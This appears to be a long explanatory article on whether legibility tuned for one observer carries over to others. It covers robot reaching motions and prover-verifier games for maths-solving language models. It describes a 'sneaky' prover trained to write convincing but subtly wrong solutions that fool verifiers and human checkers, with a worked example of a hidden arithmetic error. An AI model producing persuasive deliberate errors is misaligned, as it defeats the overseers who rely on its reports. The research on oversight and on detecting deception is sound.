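A test with only right solutions would show just the first column of percentages, which is the same in both cases. If the test also includes wrong solutions, the gain is 15 points if observers understand more and zero if they have only become more agreeable. Wen and colleagues found that people's approval of programs written by real models rose, but so did the share of programs they misjudged, from 31.3% to 45.7%.

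Right and wrong solutions should come from the same version of the system. Kirchner and colleagues' model had a helpful mode, which wrote mostly right solutions, and a "sneaky" mode, rewarded for convincing wrong ones. By the end of the first round of training, a very small classifier could tell the two modes apart almost perfectly. An observer could likewise score well by recognising a style, without checking the maths. In the main test with people, the researchers therefore took up to one right and one wrong solution to each problem from each version of the model. They had to drop about a third of the problems because 128 attempts at each were either all right or all wrong.

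Half of the solutions in such a test are wrong, which is probably a far higher share than most overseers will meet. People who expect few errors may check less carefully, so the two acceptance rates should be reported separately and not only as an average. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness as a verifier's ability to reject wrong solutions from a model that is trying to fool it. This is a harder test than sampling the helpful mode's errors, because mistakes made to deceive are harder to catch than ordinary ones.

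### An early case: splitting data by annotator

Researchers who build language datasets met a version of this problem before the current methods of tuning on ratings became common. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets of questions or sentences written by paid annotators, a few of whom had written most of the material. In OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, 84 annotators wrote 5,457 questions, and the most productive annotator wrote 24% of them.

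A random split into training and test questions puts the same annotators on both sides, so a model can do well on the test by picking up their habits. Geva and colleagues withheld all the questions that certain annotators had written, trained the language model BERT on the rest, and compared its accuracy on the withheld questions with its accuracy on a random split of the same size. For five groups of five OpenBookQA annotators, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on the withheld questions. Each withheld set contained only about 45 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are noisy, but accuracy fell in all five. In the other two datasets, it fell in only about half of such tests.

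Low accuracy might also mean that the withheld annotators wrote hard questions. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a single annotator's questions into the training data and removed the same number of other questions. If the questions were hard, such a small change should barely affect accuracy. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for the most productive annotators in two of the datasets, so the model had done poorly because it hadn't been trained on their way of writing. Accuracy hardly changed in MNLI, the third and by far the largest dataset, so difficulty was the likelier explanation there.

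These annotators wrote material for a model, whereas raters judge a model's output. But the comparison has the same structure as a test with held-out raters, whose judgements are not used in training. Geva and colleagues recommend that test data always come from different people than the training data.

### Choosing the other observers

Few developers have the resources for a full matrix, so most studies cover only part of it, and the conclusions they can support depend on who the other observers are.

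Held-out raters are usually recruited the same way as the original raters. *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* tuned a humanoid robot's movements with one person and then tested them on others. If held-out raters gain as much as the original rater, the system is not relying on one person's habits. It may still be relying on a weakness that everyone in the pool shares, such as seeing a simulated hand only from a camera angle where it wrongly appeared to grasp an object. Contractors who work from the same instructions can share weaknesses that a nurse or an engineer would not have.

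A different automated judge is much cheaper and can grade thousands of outputs in the same way. *QUBRIC* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only the judge used in training and kept the data, starting model and training settings fixed. One evaluation judge then scored every trained copy of the model, which gives several rows but only one column of the gain matrix. The results show which training judge produced the copy that the evaluation judge scored highest, but they don't give a transfer ratio, which also requires each training judge's score for its own copy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides both scores, because the judge used in training and a separate "gold-standard" judge scored the same models.

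If the second judge's score falls while the training judge's score rises, something has failed to carry over. A rise in both scores is harder to interpret, because language models often share training data and may share blind spots. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports training with either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and using the stronger GPT-OSS-120B only for evaluation. The two GPT-OSS models are from the same family, so models trained with the smaller one as judge may have an advantage unrelated to quality. Lumer and colleagues guarded against this by rescoring some results with a model from a different company. Comparison is also harder when a judge is retired, as happened with the model that graded *QUBRIC*'s main results. The experiment with different training judges had to use a newer grader, so its scores are not directly comparable with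 the earlier ones.

The most demanding test uses a different kind of overseer, such as the people in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, who have little in common with the small verifiers used in training. A gain here is good evidence that the tuning improved something many readers can use. A failure would be ambiguous, since the signal might be readable only by the verifier, or the people might know too little maths. The size of the effect is also hard to express as a ratio, because verifier scores and human accuracy are on different scales. $T$ is meaningful only if both kinds of observer judge the same items by the same measure.

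### Counting raters instead of ratings

A study with 20 observers who make 50 judgements each has 1,000 judgements, but it does not have 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about how new people will read the system. Judgements by the same person resemble each other. If $m$ is the number of judgements per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person, then $N$ judgements are worth about as much as

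$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Even a small correlation matters when each person judges many items, as the following figures for $\rho = 0.05$ show.

| Observers | Judgements each | Total | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 91 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 290 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 833 |

With 20 observers the effective number can never exceed 20 / 0.05 = 400, however long they work. The same correction applies to any kind of cluster. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) uses it for groups of 48 items about one medical question, where the same $\rho$ requires dividing the sample size by 3.35.

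Having each observer judge both the tuned and the untuned system removes part of the problem. An observer who accepts nearly everything raises both scores, and the subtraction in $G(i,j)$ cancels this effect. It does not cancel differences in how much observers benefit from the tuning, and $\rho$ should describe those differences when it is calculated from gains.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how ignoring who gave each rating affects the results. They simulated comparisons between two models, one deliberately made worse, using real safety ratings from 123 people who had all judged the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value (the chance of seeing so large a difference if the models were equally good) was 0.019 when the analysis treated each item's ratings separately and 0.045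 when it kept track of the raters. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the conclusion would have been the same. In a dataset of social media comments, where the same people rated batches of 20, keeping track of the raters increased the number of ratings needed to reach that threshold from 500 to 2,500 for simple accuracy.

Analysts can resample raters as well as items to see how much a result varies. Many times over, they draw raters at random from those in the study, allowing repeats, keep each rater's judgements together, and recalculate the result. A simpler option is to reduce each rater's judgements to one number before comparing groups, as *L2-Bench* (2026) does by averaging them.

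The raters for whom the developer tunes copies are a sample too. A study with one tuned copy and 1,000 newcomers can measure precisely how readable that copy is, but it has a sample of one for any claim about tuning for a rater in general. Suppose instead that the developer tunes eight copies, each for a different rater, and that newcomers' gains on them average 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.06. The standard error is 0.06 / √8 ≈ 0.021, and the 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from about 0.09 to 0.19. More newcomers would make the estimate for each copy more precise, but narrowing the interval much would require copies tuned for more raters.

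## Robot motion tuned for one person and watched by others

*Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* (Busch, Grizou and colleagues, 2017) reports the most direct test of transfer between people. A humanoid robot reached for one of several coloured buttons while a person tried to predict which one it would press. As soon as the person felt confident, they pressed a button of the same colour. The robot received more reward when the pair finished quickly and correctly, and it adjusted its movements over repeated trials to increase that reward. Thirty people took part.

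This reward doesn't measure legibility directly. The robot can shorten the task by moving faster or by moving in a way that lets the person start sooner. These invented timings show how the second approach can shorten the task even when it slows the robot down.

| | Straight reach | Curved reach |
|---|---|---|
| Robot presses its button | 3.0 s | 3.2 s |
| Person becomes confident | 2.2 s | 1.4 s |
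| Person presses the matching button, 1.5 s later | 3.7 s | 2.9 s |
| Both have finished | 3.7 s | 3.2 s |

The curved reach takes the robot 0.2 seconds longer but saves the pair 0.5 seconds, so training favours it. This works even if the robot has no model of why the person reacted sooner. A penalty for wrong presses also matters, because without it the robot could do well by provoking quick but mistaken guesses. In this example, the incentive to make the person react sooner ends once the person finishes before the robot, so making them confident after 1 second instead of 1.4 would gain the pair nothing.

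Dragan and Srinivasa's planner needs a formula for the movement an observer expects. In *Adaptation and Transfer of Robot Motion Policies for Close Proximity Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), Hoang Dinh, Oguz and colleagues argue that no single formula is enough, because perception of robot motion varies with the person, the task and where everyone is standing. If the robot learns from a person's reactions, all these influences affect its motion without anyone having to list them. That is convenient for the person in the experiment, but anything peculiar to that person can also affect the motion.

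The reward does avoid one problem with ratings, which is that people can approve of a movement without understanding it. Someone who finds a movement pleasant but can't tell where it is going will press late or press the wrong button, so the robot gains nothing from their approval.

### What the thirty people showed

Busch and colleagues' first finding was that rewarding efficient teamwork produced legible movement. The same team's earlier paper, *Facilitating Intention Prediction for Humans by Optimizing Robot Motions* (2015), had given them reason to expect this. In its two experiments, people got better at predicting the robot's intentions early in the movement, and the human-robot pairs finished faster and more reliably. Busch's doctoral thesis, *Optimization techniques for an ergonomic human-robot interaction* (2018), reports substantially faster predictions and fewer misinterpretations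 across several user studies.

The same person's predictions could have improved partly because that person had watched the robot throughout its training. The second finding is that movements the robot had optimised with one person were also more legible to other people. Hoang Dinh and colleagues describe the benefit as better prediction at the beginning, which can shorten the time the robot needs to adapt to a new partner. Familiarity can't easily explain this early benefit, because the new partner has not yet practised with the robot.

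The abstract of Busch and colleagues' paper gives the direction of this effect but not its size. It supports a transfer ratio above zero, but the ratio could be 0.2 or 0.9, and a developer would treat those very differently. At 0.2, most of the original person's gain would disappear whenever somebody else took over.

The new observers also did the same task as the original ones, with the same robot and the same reason to pay attention. Hoang Dinh and colleagues point out that the experiment examined transfer to other people but not to other tasks. Transfer to new tasks is a general weakness of learning movements from feedback. According to *SLOT-V*, a robot that learns a fixed way of moving usually needs retraining, and often new data, before it can move legibly in a new setting, whereas a planner can recalculate. A robot whose movements are clear to every visitor at its own workbench might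 therefore confuse them all at the next one.

Hoang Dinh and colleagues tried to address this with a method that builds movements for new tasks from ones the robot has already learned. They also added collision avoidance so that a person could reach into the same space as the robot, and extended their user studies to different tasks and people.

### How the description of a movement limits what a robot can learn

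Third, the choice of policy representation affected how universally legible the motion was. A policy representation is the set of numbers that describes a movement and that training can change. For example, a robot might learn a few numbers that bend the path of its hand, or it might learn the angle of every joint at every moment.

The 2015 experiments used dynamic movement primitives, which Hoang Dinh and colleagues explain in detail. The basic movement resembles a weight on a damped spring that pulls the hand towards its goal. A second term then pushes the hand off this course:

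$$\tau \ddot{y} = \alpha\big(\beta(y_g - y) - \dot{y}\big) + f(x), \qquad f(x) = \frac{\sum_i \psi_i(x)\,\omega_i}{\sum_i \psi_i(x)}\,x$$

Here $y$ is the hand's position, $y_g$ is the goal, and $\tau$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that set the timing and stiffness. Each $\psi_i$ is a smooth bump active during one part of the movement, and its weight $\omega_i$ sets how hard it pushes the hand during that part. The variable $x$ shrinks to zero during the movement, so the push fades and the hand reaches the goal whatever the weights are.

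Training changes only the weights. The robot tries several slightly different sets of weights, records how the person responds to each, and shifts its own weights towards the sets that worked best. It repeats this until the movement stops changing much or the trials run out.

The representation may matter because a restricted one leaves little room for private cues. Three broad bumps for each of the hand's three directions give training nine numbers to adjust. That is enough to make the hand swing wide or rise early, but not to add a quick wobble that means "red". Ten narrow bumps for each of seven joints give it seventy numbers, enough to make the elbow wobble. If the person training with the robot happened to notice that wobble, the task would go faster and the robot would keep the movement. This is an interpretation, and the finding shows only that the representation made a difference.

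When a signal has no physical link to the robot's goal, it can take a different form for each user. Roboticists have designed an interface that learns separately with each user which light to use for which message. It can end up signalling aggressive driving with an orange light to one person and a black light to another. To keep the signals understandable, the designers also push the interface towards patterns that most people expect, such as a stronger signal for a larger quantity. Without that push, either light would work equally well. A reaching arm has less freedom in how it signals because it has to end up at the button.

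The third finding may instead be due to unfinished training. Seventy numbers take more trials to tune than nine, and a person will only sit through a limited number. When the session ends, a movement described by seventy numbers may be only partly trained, with some features left over from random variation. It would then transfer badly even if it contained no cue specific to the original person. Developers could test this by continuing to train the larger representation. If newcomers come to do as well as the original person, the problem was unfinished training. If the original person's advantage keeps growing, the robot has probably found a cue that only that person reads.

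A representation can also be too small. If its bumps are too broad to produce an early swing, the robot can't learn the generic signal that would have helped everyone.

### When a better score makes the movement less clear

Training with people is slow, so many developers use a model of the observer instead. In *An Actor-Critic Approach for Legible Robot Motion Planner*, Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained one neural network to move a robot and another to predict where the movement was going. The robot's reward depended on how legible its movement was to the predictor. They then ran experiments with people and reported that people also found the movements more legible. The benefit carried over from an artificial observer to human ones, a larger step than from one person to another.

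*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces a system that can produce motion at any requested degree of legibility, and reports that it matches the best existing methods at the most legible setting. The paper tests the system only in simulation and leaves tests with people for future work. A high score in simulation shows that the system satisfies the observer model, but its motion may still be unclear to a person.

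The two came apart when Dragan and Srinivasa's robot exaggerated its movements too much. The researchers' remedy was a trust region, a limit on how far the robot may stray from efficient movement:

$$\max_{\xi}\ \text{legibility}(\xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\xi) \le \beta$$

The planner looks for the most legible path $\xi$ whose cost $C$ stays below the limit $\beta$. The observer model is a reasonable guide to what people will think only within this limit, so a higher legibility score beyond it is little evidence that people will find the path easier to read.

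This is because the cost of the path so far adds equally to every goal's detour, so it cancels out when the model converts detours into probabilities. However absurdly the robot has moved, the probabilities depend only on the relative cost of reaching each goal from its current position.

In an invented example, one cup stands half a unit to the left of the robot's midline and another stands half a unit to the right. The cost function is the hand's squared speed, added up over one unit of time. Halfway through the reach, the hand is $x$ units to the right of the midline. The detour is then $(2x-0.5)^2$ if the robot is heading for the right cup and $(2x+0.5)^2$ if it is heading for the left one. The last column adds a third possibility, that the robot is heading for neither cup, and gives it the same weight as a goal with a detour of 3.

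| Hand's position halfway | Detour, right cup | Detour, left cup | Probability of right cup | The same, if "neither" is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (straight reach) | 0 | 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 88% | 83% |
| 1 | 2.25 | 6.25 | 98% | 67% |
| 2 | 12.25 | 20.25 | over 99.9% | under 1% |

With only two possibilities, the model's confidence keeps rising as the hand sweeps far past the cup. Once the observer can conclude that the robot is doing something else, a moderate swing makes the motion easier to read, but a wide one makes it harder. The responses of Dragan and Srinivasa's viewers were closer to the last column. The limit $\beta$ has to come from tests with people, because the model's own score keeps rising.

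People can also differ in how readily they think a robot is heading for neither cup. Suppose that a tolerant rater gives "neither" the weight of a detour of 6, and a wary newcomer gives it the weight of a detour of 1. Moving the hand from 0.25 to 1 raises the tolerant rater's probability for the right cup from 73% to 96%, but lowers the newcomer's from 58% to 22%. Both see the same movement from the same place, and both know that a swing to the right suggests the right cup. Transfer is still negative, because the robot exaggerates as much as the tolerant rater will accept, which is too much for the newcomer.

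Training on a real person's reactions, as Busch and colleagues did, should protect that person from overly exaggerated movements. If a strange movement makes the person hesitate, the pair finishes later and the robot receives less reward. But the robot learns only where that person starts to hesitate, so a developer who expects a range of users would do well to keep the movements less exaggerated than that.

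Even moderate exaggeration may not help. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues ran an experiment with 14 people to find cues that people give when they reach for an object in front of somebody else. They chose four candidates, including exaggerated motion and the total duration of the reach. They then showed 30 people a simulated robot that used different combinations of these cues, and exaggeration made its intentions harder to read. Their robot also varied its hand opening and grip as it grasped objects, so the result does not necessarily contradict the benefit that Dragan and Srinivasa measured for a simple reach. It suggests that a cue's value depends on what else the observer can see.

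### When the observer stands somewhere else

An observer who shares the rater's expectations can still miss the signal by standing in the wrong place. Suppose that observers of the same two cups judge the movement by what they see and can't judge depth. If they look straight across the direction of the swing, they see all of it. If they look along it, the hand seems not to move sideways at all, and one cup hides the other. When the angle between their line of sight and the swing is $\theta$, the apparent sizes of the swing and of the gap between the cups are both multiplied by $\sin\theta$. The table compares a straight reach with one that takes the hand to 0.5 units at the halfway point, leaving out the possibility of "neither".

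| Angle between line of sight and swing | Straight reach | Wider reach | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 73% | 88% | 15 points |
| 45° | 62% | 73% | 11 points |
| 20° | 53% | 56% | 3 points |
| 0° | 50% | 50% | none |

If a rater at 90° tuned the robot, an overseer at 45° would get nearly three quarters of the benefit, but an overseer at 20° would get only about a fifth. Nobody in this example would do worse than before. *Legible Robot Pointing* reports the same pattern for a robot that points at objects, where optimising for legibility never made a pose less clear but helped more from some viewpoints than others.

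In large user studies, robot movements planned for the observer's actual viewpoint were significantly more legible than movements planned for an imaginary observer who sees everything. This comparison doesn't show how legible a movement planned for one person is to somebody watching from across the room.

A limited field of view makes the problem worse. At 20°, an observer still sees a little of the swing, but a restaurant guest sees nothing a robot waiter does behind their back. Taylor and colleagues therefore had their planner put the informative part of the path where a guest in a particular seat could see it. A robot that approaches this guest from behind has to wait until it comes into view before signalling. A guest opposite, who could have seen the whole approach, may then wait longer than necessary for the signal. The researchers could check for such side effects with their videos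 from every seat.

A robot can also learn to account for the observer's viewpoint. Nguyen, Chiu and colleagues trained an xArm6 robot arm to do this in two ways, by rewarding legible movement and by having it imitate legible demonstrations from people. Their poster, *A Robot Learning System for Viewpoint-aware Legible Motion Planning*, describes a test in which ten people watched eight videos and paused each one when they felt confident about the goal. The researchers planned movements for one viewpoint and showed them from another, which is the relevant comparison for an overseer who stands somewhere other than where the rater stood. With ten people, though, the test could detect only large differences.

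Viewpoint problems are easier to fix than private conventions. An overseer can stand where the rater stood or install a camera there. If the robot has learned to take the viewpoint as an input, the developer can enter the overseer's position instead of retraining the robot. But someone first has to notice that the viewpoint is the problem, and a rater who always watches from the same place won't notice it.

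### Planning for several observers

If several people watch a robot at once, the planner can calculate legibility separately for each of them and then combine the results. The choice of how to combine them decides who benefits. Write $L_j(\xi)$ for the legibility of path $\xi$ to observer $j$. The planner can maximise the average, or it can maximise the score of whoever understands least:

$$\max_{\xi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L_j(\xi) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{\xi} \min_j L_j(\xi)$$

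Here are invented scores for two observers on different sides of a robot.

| Path | Observer 1 | Observer 2 | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide swing to the side | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Diagonal swing | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Early lift | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The average favours the wide swing, from which Observer 2 learns almost nothing. Choosing by the lower of the two scores favours the diagonal swing, which is somewhat less clear to Observer 1 but much clearer to Observer 2. The better choice depends on what the observers have to do. The lower score matters more than the average if Observer 2 is about to reach into the robot's path, but the wide swing may be better if Observer 2 is only passing through the room.

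The second rule also works poorly when one observer's view is almost completely blocked. No path will help that person much, and the planner may make the robot's motion far less clear to everyone else for a tiny improvement. A planner could instead require a minimum score for each person who has to act and maximise the average for the rest.

Work from 2026 shows that a single path can inform one observer of the robot's goal while leaving another uninformed. In the simplest case, one person sees the robot's swing from the side and the other looks along it. This can be useful when a message concerns only one person and would distract the others. However, the two observers' scores can be almost unrelated, even though they watch the same movement. A developer who tests only with the person the robot is meant to inform would see an excellent result but would not learn whether anyone else could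 follow the movement.

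## Written reasoning tuned for one checker and read by another

Language models write far more than people can check, so developers often train them using another model as the checker. People may later have to rely on reasoning that was tuned for that model. To test whether people can follow such reasoning, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model to write maths solutions that a much smaller model could check, then asked contractors to check them too.

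Kirchner and colleagues adapted the prover-verifier game to train language models to write checkable solutions. Anil and colleagues had introduced the game in 2021 and tried it on toy problems. The idea comes from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover before accepting its claims. Several later papers build on Kirchner and colleagues' version.

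### How the game works

The prover is a language model that writes solutions to grade-school maths problems. The verifier is a smaller model that reads a problem and a solution and gives a score, which should be higher for right solutions. Kirchner and colleagues split the training problems in half, so that the two models never trained on the same problem. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier trains on a mixture of right and wrong solutions and learns to score the right ones higher.
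2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles, which the program picks at random. In the helpful role, it earns reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

The next round begins with fresh copies of both models. The only change is that the mixture now includes solutions from the latest prover. Some of these are wrong but fooled the previous verifier, so the new verifier should be harder to fool.

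One model plays both roles, with different instructions for each. Its instructions for the sneaky role are to add a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing it out. The verifier learns from pairs of solutions, as reward models do, but the known answer determines which solution in a pair should score higher. This avoids the problem of raters approving wrong answers, but the method works only where someone already has the correct answers.

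To calculate the reward, the researchers take the verifier's score for a solution and subtract the average score of the batch. Call the result $V'$. Let $s$ be $+1$ if the solution fits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and $-1$ if it doesn't:

$$R = \begin{cases} s \cdot V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here is an invented batch of four solutions with an average score of 2.

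| Solution | Score | $V'$ | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The third solution is correct, but in the helpful role it earns no more reward than the two wrong ones because its score is below average. The helpful prover is rewarded only for correct solutions that the verifier can recognise as correct.

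Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that puts correctness first and gives a fixed penalty to every solution that doesn't fit its role, but this worked less well. The two roles' styles stayed easy to tell apart throughout training, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of checking the maths. They did not test these solutions with people.

### Completeness and soundness

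Ideally, the game ends with a helpful prover $h$ and a verifier $v$ that have two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover always writes a right solution and the verifier always accepts it. Soundness means that no prover $\pi'$ of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. With 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the definitions are:

$$\text{Completeness: for every problem } x,\ h(x) \text{ is right and } v(x, h(x)) = 1$$

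$$\text{Soundness: for every } x \text{ and } \pi',\ \text{if } \pi'(x) \text{ is wrong, then } v(x, \pi'(x)) = 0$$

Kirchner and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the game has an equilibrium exactly when both properties hold. In this version, the verifier commits to a strategy first, the prover gives its best response, and the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real language models don't meet these conditions, so the researchers used approximations. To estimate soundness, they trained new sneaky provers to attack each verifier and counted the training steps until one succeeded. Attacks generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power.

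A verifier that withstands these attacks might still fail against one that nobody tried. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes later work on firmer guarantees. Hammond and Adam-Day study when an equilibrium of such a game amounts to a valid proof system. Amit and colleagues' "self-proving models" must convince a fixed, hand-specified verifier each time they answer a question, and the verifier must be sound against every possible prover. Where someone can write such a verifier, an overseer could trust its verdict without reading the proof, but this doesn't make the reasoning readable.

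Both definitions refer to a particular verifier. A prover could fully satisfy them with solutions that no person can follow, so legibility to people needs a separate test.

### What the contractors could check

In the main test, the 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements under the 45-second limit. They judged solutions from the helpful prover at different rounds, the model before this training, and a comparison model that earned reward only for right answers.

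Training on correctness alone made solutions harder to judge. The comparison model's solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately than the untuned model's solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where an overseer's check matters most.

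With the helpful prover, contractors became faster and more accurate over the rounds. Since the test included wrong solutions, this is good evidence that training a prover against a small verifier can also help people.

The size of the benefit depends on the comparison. By the last round, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as they judged the untuned model's. The untuned model had already learned from human-written maths, and its solutions were quite readable. The improvement over the rounds therefore seems to have made up for clarity that the model lost early in training. In the gain matrix, the contractors' gain is roughly zero over the untuned model but considerable over the model trained only for correctness. A developer who wants a model that is good at maths will probably care more about the second comparison, because the untuned model solved far fewer problems.

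Each contractor made an average of about 213 judgements. If judgements by the same person had a correlation of 0.05, all 15,983 would be as informative as about 1,400 independent ones. That is still a substantial test, especially since every contractor saw a balanced selection from each version. A more serious limitation is that the evidence that small verifiers make solutions readable to people comes from a single training run of the helpful prover, with one size of verifier.

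### Solutions written to mislead

Kirchner and colleagues also report that people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. This claim rests on the potentially flawed pilot, in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order. Fatigue could explain the decline, but practice can't, since it should have made people better at judging the later rounds.

Some separate evidence suggests that the flaws became harder to spot. GPT-4 graded small portions of each sneaky solution. The worst portion stayed very bad throughout, while the average portion improved, so the errors were becoming more localised. In one late example, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons, not three, and each pays $100 instead of $75. Every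 other step follows. A contractor with 45 seconds and no calculator could easily miss the error.

If the pilot result is real, people share some of the small verifier's weaknesses as well as some of its strengths. A wrong solution from a model trained to fool the verifier would then also be more likely to fool a person. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using such solutions to train models that critique other models' work.

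In another comparison in the pilot, the researchers removed the roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. They continued each round until overoptimisation had pushed the prover's accuracy below 20%, then trained the next verifier on the resulting solutions. The verifiers generally became harder to fool, but contractors' accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. The pilot's flaws apply here too, but the result suggests that a better verifier doesn't automatically lead to more readable solutions.

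### When the verifier was too small or too large

In the main human test, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. Verifiers that used up to about a sixtieth as much gave similar training curves, but the method failed outside that range.

With a verifier 10,000 times smaller than the prover, training became unstable and produced a weak prover whose solutions were hard to follow. In one problem, which asks for the age of a girl's father, the solution opens with sentence after sentence about introducing useful concepts and notations, turns the ages into dollars, and ends with 385 instead of the correct answer, 45. The researchers give sample solutions and training curves for this verifier but no contractor results.

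Training failed in a different way when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover became good at maths but wrote solutions that were hard to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool from round to round. The contractors judged these solutions in the pilot.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest a reason for each failure. A verifier that is too limited may be unable to check solutions at all, and then its scores can't guide the prover towards clear ones. A verifier very similar to the prover makes mistakes that the sneaky prover can easily predict. The second failure may also occur because a reader as capable as the writer can fill in missing steps, so the writer has little incentive to include them.

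They also say that poor settings might explain both failures. The main setting they tuned was how much of the verifier's training mixture came from each earlier round. They tuned it for the verifier a thousand times smaller than the prover and used the same value for the other sizes. The workable range might be wider if they chose a value for each size.

Developers would need to test with people to find which size of verifier best stands in for a person. People may be better than a small model at noticing that a story makes no sense, but worse at checking ten multiplications in 45 seconds. The best size may also change as provers improve, so developers would need to repeat the test.

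### The legibility tax

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports that the helpful prover solved roughly 60% of problems, while the model trained only for correctness solved roughly 80%. This loss of accuracy, called the legibility tax, gives developers a reason to skip legibility training, particularly if their competitors do.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the tax, because their prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. A person would probably do worse too if their first attempt at a hard problem had to be publishable. The researchers suggested training one model to find the answer and another to rewrite its working so that people can read it.

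In the decoupled game, the researchers first train a solver only to get answers right, then leave it unchanged. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions in one of two roles. As a faithful translator, it has to keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. As a sneaky translator, it sees the right answer and has to argue convincingly for a wrong one. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, as before.

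The decoupled game needs a different definition of completeness from Kirchner and colleagues', which requires the prover to be right on every problem. Here, the verifier must accept the translation whenever the answer is right, but the solver is allowed to be wrong sometimes. A system can therefore be fully checkable without being fully accurate, which is a more realistic goal.

The researchers used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. They measured accuracy on 1,024 new problems.

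| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from an ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. But the comparison with the ordinary game may overstate the new method's advantage, because the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. The researchers acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the ordinary prover's low accuracy.

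It is also unclear how much the translator improved legibility. Its solutions became shorter and more structured, and the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the second verifier than the first. But no people judged the solutions. A translator could avoid the tax by just copying the solver's text, so a low tax is valuable only if the translation is easier to read.

A faithful translator also has to keep the solver's wrong answers, so if it is rewarded for being convincing, it may learn to present mistakes persuasively. The researchers therefore penalised translations that kept a wrong answer and scored above average with the verifier. Even if this works, the overseer sees only an argument for the answer, and still has to read the original working to learn how the solver reached it.

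### Reasoning that weaker models can finish

Prover-verifier games tune a model's writing for a particular reader. Roytburg and colleagues studied whether reasoning that nobody had tuned for a reader still helped weaker models. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 openly available models. The problems came from maths competitions, graduate-level science and the logic section of the American law school entrance test.

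Their main measure, first-order transfer utility, is the average accuracy of weaker models that try to finish a problem after reading growing portions of a trace:

$$\text{FOTU}(T) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mu_T(x)$$

Here $T$ is the model that wrote the traces, and $X$ is the set of cut-off points (2%, 4%, and so on up to 100%). The term $\mu_T(x)$ is the share of problems that the weaker models solve after reading the first $x$% of $T$'s traces.

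A trace could score well by giving away the answer in its first line. The researchers therefore added a second measure of how evenly the help is spread. They record the point at which the weaker model first gets each problem right, and let $h(x)$ be the share of problems for which this happens at $x$:

$$\text{SOTU}(T) = \frac{-\sum_{x \in X} h(x) \log h(x)}{\log |X|}$$

They calculate this for each weaker model and average the results. The value is 1 if the first right answers are spread evenly over the trace and 0 if they all come at the same point.

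An invented example with four cut-off points shows what the two measures capture. The assumption is that once a weaker model has solved a problem, it will solve it again when shown more of the trace.

| | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with writer A's traces | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy with writer B's traces | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

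The two writers' complete traces are equally useful, but most of the help in B's comes in the last quarter, so a reader who lost track halfway through would have got little from them.

Two weak readers, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, ranked the 12 models very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A somewhat stronger third reader, OLMo-3-7B, gave similar rankings. This suggests that what makes a trace useful to one small model tends to make it useful to others. However, these readers probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence about other kinds of readers. Roytburg and colleagues leave the question of human readers to future work.

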